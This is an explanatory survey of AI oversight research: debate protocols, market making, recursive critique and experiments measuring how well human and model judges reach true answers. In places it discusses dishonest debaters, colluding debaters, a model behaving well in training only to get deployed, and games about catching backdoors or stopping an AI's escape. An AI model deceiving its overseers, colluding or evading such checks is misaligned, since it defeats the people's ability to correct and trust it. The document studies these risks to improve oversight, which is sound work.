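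Bob loses 0.4 whether or not he waits. Waiting would reduce his loss from 0.6 to 0.4 if all rounds had equal weight, but the rules give earlier rounds less weight, and in this example they divide the 0.6 by 1.5. His low first estimate also saves him about 0.27 by making Alice less likely to get her bonus, but he would still have done better to be honest.

Suppose Alice presents the 1,000-step argument with one false step. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0 and says that exactly one step is false, with each equally likely. Each step then has a 0.999 probability of being true. If Alice says "too low" about any step, she has a 99.9% chance of gaining 0.001 and a 0.1% chance of losing 0.999, so on average she gains nothing. In ordinary debate, she would have won almost every time.

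But Bob can say the same about an honest argument whose 1,000 steps are all true. His estimate for the conclusion is then completely wrong, but his estimate for each step is off by only 0.001, so Alice gains almost nothing by correcting him. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the claim by at most ρ × ε. ρ is 1.5 for the claim that needs two of its three subclaims and 1,000 for the 1,000-step argument.

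Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. The claim would fail if a quarter of the supportive studies, or a sixth of all studies, were wrong. An error of 25% in each supportive study's probability can therefore change the answer completely, and ρ is 4. Many mathematical proofs are much less stable. The researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a language that a computer can check, and reserve the new protocol for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence.

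If Alice is honest and has a stable argument, over d rounds of splitting she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. If she sometimes answers wrongly, an honest Bob can reduce her average earnings roughly in proportion to how often she is wrong. If she has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

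The theorem shows that honesty wins on average, but it is less conclusive about whether honesty is computationally feasible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob needs only a limited number of calls to Alice's own abilities. That limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Bob may need far fewer calls than the limit, but with large splits the theorem doesn't guarantee that he has enough computing power to be honest.

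The proof also doesn't give a practical way to build this Bob. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find, so training would have to find him some other way. The theorem does establish that Alice will answer nearly every question correctly if training reaches an equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy that does best given that Bob will respond as well as he can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, and expect her average reward to show whether training has worked.

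An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and a version dated July 2026 contains the correction.

Barnes and Christiano noticed that the method of scoring probabilities also matters. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, an honest debater says 98%, while a dishonest one might say 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a proper scoring rule, like those for the counterfactual oracle. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 when the claim is true but loses 5.3 when it's false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

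### Choosing what to check at random

The three researchers who fixed the theorem later designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A person judges the last subclaim.

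Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of published papers support a claim, when most don't. She must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she lists as supportive, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could change the result. Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

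For other kinds of argument, Bob weights the subclaims so that every set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible and picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. The smallest possible sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and Li and colleagues show that it equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. If Alice's claim is false, Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ. He needs to understand only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, so Alice gains nothing by hiding an error from him.

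Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates would catch Alice at least once with 95% probability. That is many debates for one question, but if each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 9.5 billion claims.

Here each debater's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does, and this holds on every question rather than only on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, but they don't prove that training would succeed.

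The guarantee also depends heavily on reliable human judgments, because the theorem defines those judgments as correct. If people misjudged 1% of the final claims at random, an honest Alice would lose about 31 of 3,100 debates through their mistakes, while Bob might catch a dishonest Alice in only about three. A single loss would no longer show that Alice lied, and the judge would have to detect a small difference between how often an honest and a dishonest Alice lose.

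Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can use many fewer human judgments if the debaters and the judge can ask what a person would say but can't examine the person's reasoning. To be right 95% of the time in this example, Bob and the judge together need at least 922 judgments. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs only one, but Bob has to examine the whole argument. To do much better, researchers would need to know something about how people judge claims that lets them infer one judgment from others.

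### Whether debaters can learn from verdicts

The theorems above compare strategies, but a model in training has to learn which arguments a judge will accept. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study how debaters could learn this from verdicts. In each round, the debaters get a new question, one proposes an answer, both argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer.

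In one of their examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and the proposer can make one of two arguments. One is conclusive, so the judge gives the right verdict whatever the opponent says. The other leaves the verdict up to the opponent. The proposer doesn't know which argument is which, so it keeps any answer and argument that win and drops any that lose. With probability 1/4, it starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. It then loses and tries something else if the opponent challenges it, but if the opponent agrees, it wins and repeats its mistake forever.

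An opponent may have no reason to challenge a wrong answer if its goal is to minimise its losses in the worst case. A proposer that always has the right answer and the conclusive argument will win every round, so the worst case is the same whatever the opponent does. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided, which forces it to challenge wrong answers. The expected number of mistakes then falls from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total. The choice of objective therefore matters, but actual training might avoid the problem anyway. An opponent rewarded for each win would learn to disagree because it wins more often that way.

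In another example, even debaters with the better objective may get half of the questions wrong, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest exploring cooperative training. But the cooperating debaters in their example are both trying to minimise mistakes, and developers can't reward this directly when they don't know the true answers. Rewarding the debaters for agreeing instead would bring back the risk of collusion.

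The result about wrong verdicts is more worrying. In ordinary online learning, where a learner eventually sees the right answers, k wrong answers cause roughly k mistakes plus a smaller amount. In debate, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner would make if every verdict were right. Debaters recover less easily because they see only verdicts. In one example, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play, if all the verdicts are right, but at least 1.5k if k verdicts are wrong on average.

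These results show that a winning honest strategy may exist and still be hard to learn, especially from a judge who makes mistakes. They concern ideal learners facing the worst possible sequence of questions, so they don't predict how well a language model would do in a particular training run.

### Checking one model without an opponent

Outside training, people usually have one model's answer and no second debater. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when a person can still decide whether to believe that answer. In their protocol, the person asks for details and checks them, and each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out.

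For these protocols to work, each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. In the researchers' example, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule, such as whether a speaker is free, against fixed records. The model can't predict which requirement will be checked next. Asking for clarification doesn't count as evidence, because the answer may be persuasive without making the claim any more likely to be true.

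Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also makes a true claim more likely to fail. If each check passes a bad schedule at most 90% of the time, even allowing for the organiser's mistakes, the schedule's chance of passing 29 checks is below 5%. If the model and the organiser together handle each check correctly 99% of the time, a good schedule passes all 29 only about 75% of the time. At 99.9%, it passes about 97% of the time.

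Zhang and colleagues also model how effort, expertise and fatigue affect a person's reliability. They find conditions under which their guarantee covers a series of small checks but not one big check with the same total effort. This makes the approach practical for some tasks, if someone can establish how often each check fails. The guarantee holds whether or not the model is honest, but it doesn't cover training, because the model is already fixed.

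The researchers also ran simulations in which a second language model did the checking, using difficult science and general-knowledge questions. Answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would do the checking.

The 1,000-step argument is as hard for this method as for debate. A person would have to check 950 of its steps to have a 95% chance of finding the false one. Even if they judged each step correctly 99.9% of the time, they would accept a correct argument only about 39% of the time.

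## Predicting what a judge will believe after further argument

A person checking a model's answer has to think of the right objections. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes having a second model raise them during training and discarding that model afterward. The first model, the predictor, learns to predict what a judge will believe about a question after seeing the arguments. The second, the adversary, is rewarded for finding material that changes the prediction. When the adversary can't find any more, the prediction should match what the judge would still believe after further argument.

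### How the two models earn reward

For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the judge will assign to "yes" at the end.
2. The adversary, which can consult the predictor, adds an argument or a piece of evidence.
3. The models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
4. The judge reads everything the adversary has shown and states a final probability.

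Write p for the prediction in one round, p′ for the prediction in the next, and J for the judge's final probability. In each round the models earn

predictor: J ln p + (1 − J) ln(1 − p)

adversary: |p′ − p|

In the last round, J can take the place of p′. The predictor's reward is a proper scoring rule, so the predictor does best by reporting the value of J it expects. The adversary gets the same reward for moving the prediction up or down, so it can argue for "yes" in one round and "no" in the next.

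Suppose the question is whether a drug helps patients over 70, and that the predictor, early in its training, goes by first impressions:

| Round | Prediction | What the adversary shows | Next figure | Adversary earns | Predictor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | The trial's authors picked this age group after seeing the results | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | A second trial picked the group in advance and still found a benefit | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.82 |
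| 3 | 0.55 | The first criticism again, in other words | 0.55 (the judge) | 0 | −0.69 |

If the question comes up again, the predictor will earn the most reward by answering 0.55 at the start. After training, people ask only the predictor. For open questions, it gives a probability distribution over the answers the judge might write.

"AI safety via market making" takes its name from prediction markets. Suppose a share that pays $1 if an event happens costs $0.50, and a trader with $100 can raise the chance of the event to 75%. The trader buys 200 shares, which are then worth $150 on average. If the trader could instead lower the chance to 25%, betting against the event would earn just as much. A stable price therefore suggests that no trader can change the chance further. In Hubinger's design, the event is the judge's final answer and the traders' actions are arguments.

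### Why Hubinger wanted models that look one step ahead

Hubinger noticed that market making resembles Katja Grace's older idea of paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Christiano had concluded that Grace's idea was unworkable because the liar could collect more money by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Market making has the same problem if the adversary maximizes its total reward across rounds. So each model must be myopic, meaning that it maximizes only its reward in the current round. The adversary then does best by showing all the information that pushes the prediction in one direction in a single round.

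Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage. Debaters have to plan several moves ahead within a debate but must not plan beyond it, because a model that plans further might behave well in training just to get deployed. It is hard to tell from a model's internal workings how far ahead it plans. Hubinger expects it to be easier to tell whether a model plans ahead at all, which is the only check market making needs. He also proposes using the predictor to help with this check, by having it predict what the judge would conclude about either model after examining it.

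### How it differs from approval, erasure and debate

An oracle trained on first impressions would answer that the drug helps, because the judge initially finds this 80% likely. The market-making predictor gets more reward for answering 55%. Making its answer attractive would not increase that reward, since in the basic design the judge reads only the adversary's material. In the earlier invented example, a judge who has heard the best objection to each answer accepts the flawed one 40% of the time and the correct one 80% of the time. A predictor asked about each answer would give these figures, so the flawed answer would lose despite its initial appeal.

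A counterfactual oracle can predict a plain fact, such as a company's profit, and is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. The market-making predictor always predicts the judge's belief, and the adversary sees each prediction before choosing what to show the judge, so the predictor could influence the belief it is predicting. For example, its prediction could prompt the adversary to show an argument that makes the judge easier to predict. Hubinger wants the predictor to ignore this influence, as a counterfactual oracle would, and says developers would have to verify that it does.

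Unlike a debater, the market-making adversary doesn't have to defend any answer, and people end up using the predictor, which never argues. Market making can also cover more positions than debate. In the debate between Alaska and Bali, neither side could win by suggesting Hawaii, but the adversary could suggest it in any round. Hubinger thought this probably made the final belief better than the one debate would reach, though he said in the discussion of his post that he didn't believe this very strongly.

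### When a stable belief is false

The design assumes that a belief is probably true if no further argument can change it. But suppose a moving anecdote raises a judge's belief in a false claim to 0.90, and the full statistics lower it only to 0.70. If nothing else changes the judge's mind, the predictor earns the most by answering 0.70, and the adversary has nothing left to gain.

Hubinger acknowledges that market making shares this problem with debate. A commenter described an extreme case in which the adversary's first message persuades the judge to give an extreme probability and read nothing else, so the judge never sees a rebuttal, even if a perfect one exists.

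Hubinger proposes to fix this with cross-examination, as in debate. The adversary can question saved copies of itself or inspect their internal workings. Exposing a lie changes the prediction, which earns the adversary reward, so it should learn that lying doesn't increase its reward. This helps if the judge abandons a claim on learning that it was a lie, but not if the judge goes on believing it. It also doesn't help with the anecdote, which may be true.

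A judge may also be unable to take in enough information to reach the truth. In an example adapted from the discussion, 600 of 1,000 coins show heads, but the judge has time to look at only ten. The judge counts the heads among those ten and assumes that half of the other 990 are heads, so the final estimate is between 495 and 505, whichever coins the adversary shows. Similarly, a 1,000-step rebuttal won't change the mind of a judge who can follow only 50 steps. The judge's false belief will look as stable as a true one that has no rebuttal. With an obfuscated argument, the adversary may not even know which step to attack.

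Some questions take longer to settle than any training run allows. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people still argue about. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns what the judge believes at that point. Hubinger intended to continue until the prediction settled, which would leave the slowest questions out of training. He said he couldn't predict how the model would then answer them. The commenter was especially concerned about urgent, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to support a proposed system of government by AI.

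The order of the arguments can matter too. Suppose a judge gives more weight to whichever side they hear first. They give "yes" a probability of 0.70 if they hear the case for "yes" first and 0.30 if they hear the case for "no" first, and nothing changes their mind afterwards. Both beliefs are stable, so we can't use stability to tell which is closer to the truth.

Training may not settle on either 0.70 or 0.30 as the predictor's answer. If the predictor answers 0.70, the adversary can earn 0.40 by starting with the case for "no". If the predictor then learns to answer 0.30, the adversary can earn 0.40 again by starting with the case for "yes". Training settles only if the adversary chooses the order at random and the predictor answers 0.50, which is never what the judge ends up believing. Testing several judges with different orders would reveal the problem, but someone would still have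 to decide which belief to trust.

A commenter used the coin example to argue that this kind of instability may be common. If the predictor can anticipate which ten coins the judge will see, it can predict the final estimate from the start, and the adversary gets no reward. If the adversary picks coins at random, each new coin changes the prediction by about half a head, so the adversary is rewarded for being unpredictable. Hubinger replied that such an adversary isn't myopic in his sense, because it accounts for how its behavior affects the predictor's training. He wanted one that treats the predictor as fixed and chooses the best argument against it. The commenter doubted that training would produce such an adversary, even with unlimited data.

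### Letting the judge consult the predictor

The same commenter thought that market making could settle fewer questions than debate. A debate judge only has to tell which of two arguments is better, whereas a market-making judge has to reach the right conclusion from what it is shown. In the earlier debate about the sum of 1,024 numbers, Bob exposed the false total in 21 claims. A market-making judge who can add only two numbers at a time has no reason to believe what the adversary says about half the list, so the adversary would have to go through all 1,023 additions. The commenter therefore compared market making to NP, where the judge must check a complete proof, and debate to the larger class PSPACE.

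Hubinger responded by letting the adversary cite the predictor's answers to other questions as evidence. The judge can check these citations by asking the predictor. If a list has one number, the judge looks at it. For a longer list, the judge accepts only arguments such as "The predictor gives 24,000 for the first half and 26,000 for the second, so the total is 50,000."

If the predictor is wrong about a one-number list, the adversary can earn reward by showing the number to the judge. A predictor whose answers no argument can overturn must get all the one-number lists right. It must also get two-number lists right, because the adversary can use the correct parts to refute any wrong total. The same reasoning extends to lists of four, eight and eventually 1,024 numbers. In the end, the predictor answers 50,000 immediately, and the judge has only one addition to check.

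A more general version of this argument puts market making in EXP, which contains PSPACE. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* lists market making there alongside amplification. If the judge can also use pointers, which are references to texts too long to read in full, market making reaches R, the class of all yes-or-no problems a program can solve. Like the proofs about amplification, these results assume a perfect model.

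The commenter worried about what happens before the predictor is perfect. If it gets one half of the list wrong, the judge will accept a wrong total, and training will reinforce the mistake. Wrong answers can also support each other, as in the amplification example where a person answers each of two questions about a bank by asking the model the other question.

The remedy is again to make each answer depend only on answers to smaller questions. Hubinger thought a judge could in theory ensure this for anything a computer can calculate, but the commenter doubted that people could do it in practice. Someone else expected correct answers to spread gradually from simple cases to harder ones, but agreed that many questions have no obvious simpler case. A debater can at least point out a circular argument if it is short enough to fit in the debate.

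### A test with prompted models

Few researchers seem to have followed up on the proposal. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version without any training. They prompted a model to answer a question with a claim, its reasoning and a probability. They then prompted the same model to write a one-sentence argument that would change the probability as much as possible, and asked it to answer again. They repeated this until the model had given ten answers or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

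The researchers tried this with 16 models on five sets of questions about common misconceptions, everyday knowledge and ethics. The final answers were more accurate than the first in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The seven Qwen models improved most, by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on each set. The GPT and Llama models improved by an average of about 1 to 5 points on four sets and got slightly worse on the fifth, which was about justice. OpenAI's two open-weight models got worse on four of the five sets.

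These results show that arguing against a model's first answer often helps, but they provide little evidence about market making as a way to train an oracle. The model didn't have to predict the final belief of a separate judge, and no model earned a reward. Gho and colleagues also didn't compare their method with simply asking the model to think again, so rethinking alone might explain some of the improvement. Their stopping rule was loose, since probabilities of 0.41, 0.50 and 0.60 would count as settled even though the answer had changed from "no" to "yes". They report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they don't explain how they ran the debates.

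## Whether judges reach truer answers: tests without training

Gho and colleagues left open whether a second look would have helped as much. The same question arises in any experiment that keeps the models fixed and measures only a judge's accuracy. The experimenters know the correct answers independently (the ground truth), give the judge some kind of help, and count the correct verdicts. How much credit the help deserves depends on what that count is compared with.

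### What to compare a debate with

The simplest test compares a judge's accuracy after a debate with the same judge's accuracy when answering alone. Any gain includes the effect of everything the debate provides, such as new facts and more time spent on the question. To isolate the opponent's effect, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Consultancy also resembles ordinary training on approval, where a person hears only one model's case for its answer.

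How debate compares with consultancy depends partly on who picks the consultant's answer. In many experiments, the researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a model would answer 90% of the questions correctly on its own. A judge who always believed it would then be right 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time with assigned answers, which is much easier for debate to beat. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore prefer open consultancy, where the model defends the answer it came up with. Assigned answers are still useful for testing how easily a dishonest consultant could mislead a judge.

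Many experiments also let the debaters read a text that the judge can't see, often a long story with multiple-choice questions about it. The judge starts out close to guessing, and the debaters can quote passages that software has verified. This imitates an oracle that knows more than its judge, but a debate can then help just by showing the judge the relevant passage. If the judge can see the whole problem, the debate has to help the judge reason about it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in the reading experiments shrinks when judges can see the story, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence. An oracle's judge would often have no software to verify the quotes.

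### Criticising the critics

The early experiments on splitting up questions combined the splitting with training, so they don't isolate how much splitting helps a judge. Christiano and colleagues used puzzles in 2018, and Wu and colleagues used real text in 2021, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) tested a different kind of recursion in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They start from the common belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Since a critique also has to be produced, checking a critique may be easier still. In their design, a critic reads two answers to a question, explains what is wrong with them and gives its own answer. A second-level critic does the same after reading both answers and two such critiques, and further levels repeat the process. Unlike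 a debate judge, a critic can reject both sides.

The first test used only people. Thirty-two graduates worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, with up to 20 minutes per question at each level. A second-level critique uses the work of five people, so the fair comparison is with a vote that takes about the same effort. The last column below gives the better of two such votes, one among first answers and one among critiques.

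| Test | One answer | One critique | One second-level critique | Best vote with equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, and people became more confident. But most of the gain over a single answer came from having five people work on the question. The second-level critique beat the best vote by at most 4 percentage points, which is fewer than three questions out of 64. A third level beat the best vote by 4 points in English and 3 in mathematics, the two subjects where it was tried. The pattern is encouraging, but it would disappear if a few questions had gone the other way.

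Wen, Lou and colleagues then gave people answers and critiques written by two Qwen2.5 models. On difficult mathematics questions, people alone were right 43.8% of the time and the larger model 63.3%. People who read two of the model's answers reached 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques reached 70.3%, so people could improve on a model that outperformed them. With another level of critiques, their accuracy fell to 65.6%. Accuracy also fell at this level in two of the other three combinations of model and subject. The researchers had removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, so the test left out the mistakes that every copy of the model makes.

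Models did much worse as critics. In most tests, they had difficulty improving on the first answers at any level of critique. Given one right and one wrong answer, Qwen2.5 14B reached the right answer 55.5% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 42.3%. When both answers were wrong, Qwen reached the right one about once in 90 attempts. It mostly repeated what the answers agreed on, which left little for further levels of critique to use. These models are small by current standards and had not been trained to criticise.

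### When the judge falls further behind

An oracle may become much more capable than any judge available. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what would happen by having models of different abilities play against each other. They used Elo ratings, the system from chess in which the weaker player wins one game in eleven if the players' ratings differ by 400 points:

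P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer)/400)).

Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent in each of four games. In debate, the overseer judged between two debaters. In the other three, it looked for a saboteur in the party game Mafia, searched programs for a hidden backdoor, or tried to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario. The researchers then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. (This is itself a measure of approval, and they admit that it is imperfect.)

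In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did about as well as less capable ones. The result for debaters makes sense, because a stronger debater argues better for whichever side it gets. Two of the three other question sets gave similar results. On the third, neither more capable judges nor more capable debaters did much better.

Engels and colleagues also considered a recursive arrangement, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Each step is easier, but every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape scenario. All four rates fall as the gap grows.

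Debate scores far higher than the other games, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's 51.7% is less impressive than the ranking suggests. The estimates also come from extending fitted lines, and the models were only role-playing their opposition. The estimates are therefore better evidence that oversight gets harder as gaps widen than of how often it would fail.

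### Debate experiments from 2022 to 2024

The first modern debate experiments produced conflicting results, and hiding the text from the judge explains much of the conflict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises this history. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about long passages. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had debaters argue about a story that the judge couldn't read, and debate beat consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were optimised for persuasiveness.

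*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model. The results up to 2024 therefore gave more support to debate as a way to bring out hidden evidence than as a way to improve a judge's reasoning.

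### People who start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues studied whether debate can correct judges who already believe something false. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research into them and then gave up. One side in the debate pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't work yet.

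Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each wrote three statements of up to 100 words. Neither could concede, and neither could see a text that was hidden from the judge. The researchers recruited 507 people online as judges and asked them not to look anything up. Each judge first answered a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and roughly half got it wrong. All the judges then chose between the two specific claims, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

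Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant. The researchers report p = .028 for the first change, after correcting for the number of tests they ran. If debate made no difference, a change this large would therefore be unlikely. The second change could easily be chance. Two more groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before any group discussion, so they provide further evidence:

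| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate (main group) | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, later talked to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later talked to two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

Neither of the last two gains is statistically significant in the researchers' own tests. But across all three debate groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Fifty-eight people changed to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The combined groups therefore give stronger evidence that debate helped than the main group alone, but show a smaller gain, about 10 points instead of 16.

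The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. With only 80 people in the consultancy group, a rough 95% interval for the effect of consultancy runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 12, so it could have helped as much as debate did. The clearest warning about consultancy is that hearing one side may make people surer without making them more likely to be right. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, while accuracy didn't improve. Confidence rose less after debate, from 58 to 68 in the main group.

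Prior beliefs strongly influenced people's answers. Of the 143 people across the three debate groups who began with the wrong general belief, 28% picked the right statement before the debate and 44% after it, so they still picked the false statement more often than the true one. Among the 181 who began with the right belief, the share picking the right statement rose from 65% to 70%. Debate helped the misinformed more, though they also had more room to improve.

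Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction would spread to related questions. Another group read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about a different aspect. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the main group. But this wasn't significantly better than guessing, so it is only weak evidence that people had revised their wider belief.

### Panels of judges

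If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people, with each group's members having read the same debate, and counted their votes. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter is the highest accuracy after a debate in any of the human tests. The gain from before to after the debate has an adjusted p of .028 under both methods.

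The groups existed only in the analysis, and their votes came from people already counted in the three debate groups, so this isn't separate confirmation that debate works. The result is also about what arithmetic predicts, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would be right 62.8% of the time. Shared errors were a problem here too. Groups in which most people had started with the wrong general belief were right only 44.4% of the time after the debate, even with weighted votes.

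Weighting verdicts by confidence makes sense here because people who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the groups the researchers combined for this test. Someone training an oracle could use only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard the rest.

Discussing the debate was less useful. People who did so in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes were right 63.0% of the time before and 62.2% after, while their confidence rose by another 5 points. In groups of one person and two models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

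### Models in the judge's chair

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models, which usually do the judging in training. These are the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
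| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant at the usual .05 level. Claude Sonnet 4's loss is just short of significance. Consultancy also reduced its accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041), so the loss may not be specific to debate. GPT-5.2's gain comes from 13 verdicts that changed to the right answer and 2 that changed to the wrong one. The models judged about 100 pairs of statements, each debated in two orders, so some of these changes may involve the same pair twice.

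The small models' losses came from a bias toward whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Better arguments from the honest debater are unlikely to fix this bias. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when the researchers tested it with assigned beliefs.

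Because the larger models could already answer most of the questions, the researchers also prompted judges to hold either the right or the wrong general belief, and to argue from it but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. When judges held the wrong belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy had the opposite effect to debate. It raised accuracy from 11% to 21% with the wrong belief and lowered it from 92% to 75% with the right one, as expected of a judge that tends to believe whoever it is talking to.

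These results are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to an assigned belief may be failing to evaluate the debate, or it may be following the instruction to take that perspective. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have found their instructions contradictory.

In three-judge panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25.1% of judges who disagreed with the majority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of judges in the majority. This conformity did not favor the right answer. Minority judges prompted with the right belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those prompted with the wrong belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. With seven judges, these figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

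Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in this setting, which would count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for this is thin. In three-judge panels, minority judges who started with the right answer and those who started with the wrong one did not switch at significantly different rates, and the prompt may simply have made the wrong belief harder to change. The effect of mixing different models is better supported. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

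Requiring agreement lowered accuracy the most. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Using seven judges instead of three didn't reliably improve any method's final accuracy.

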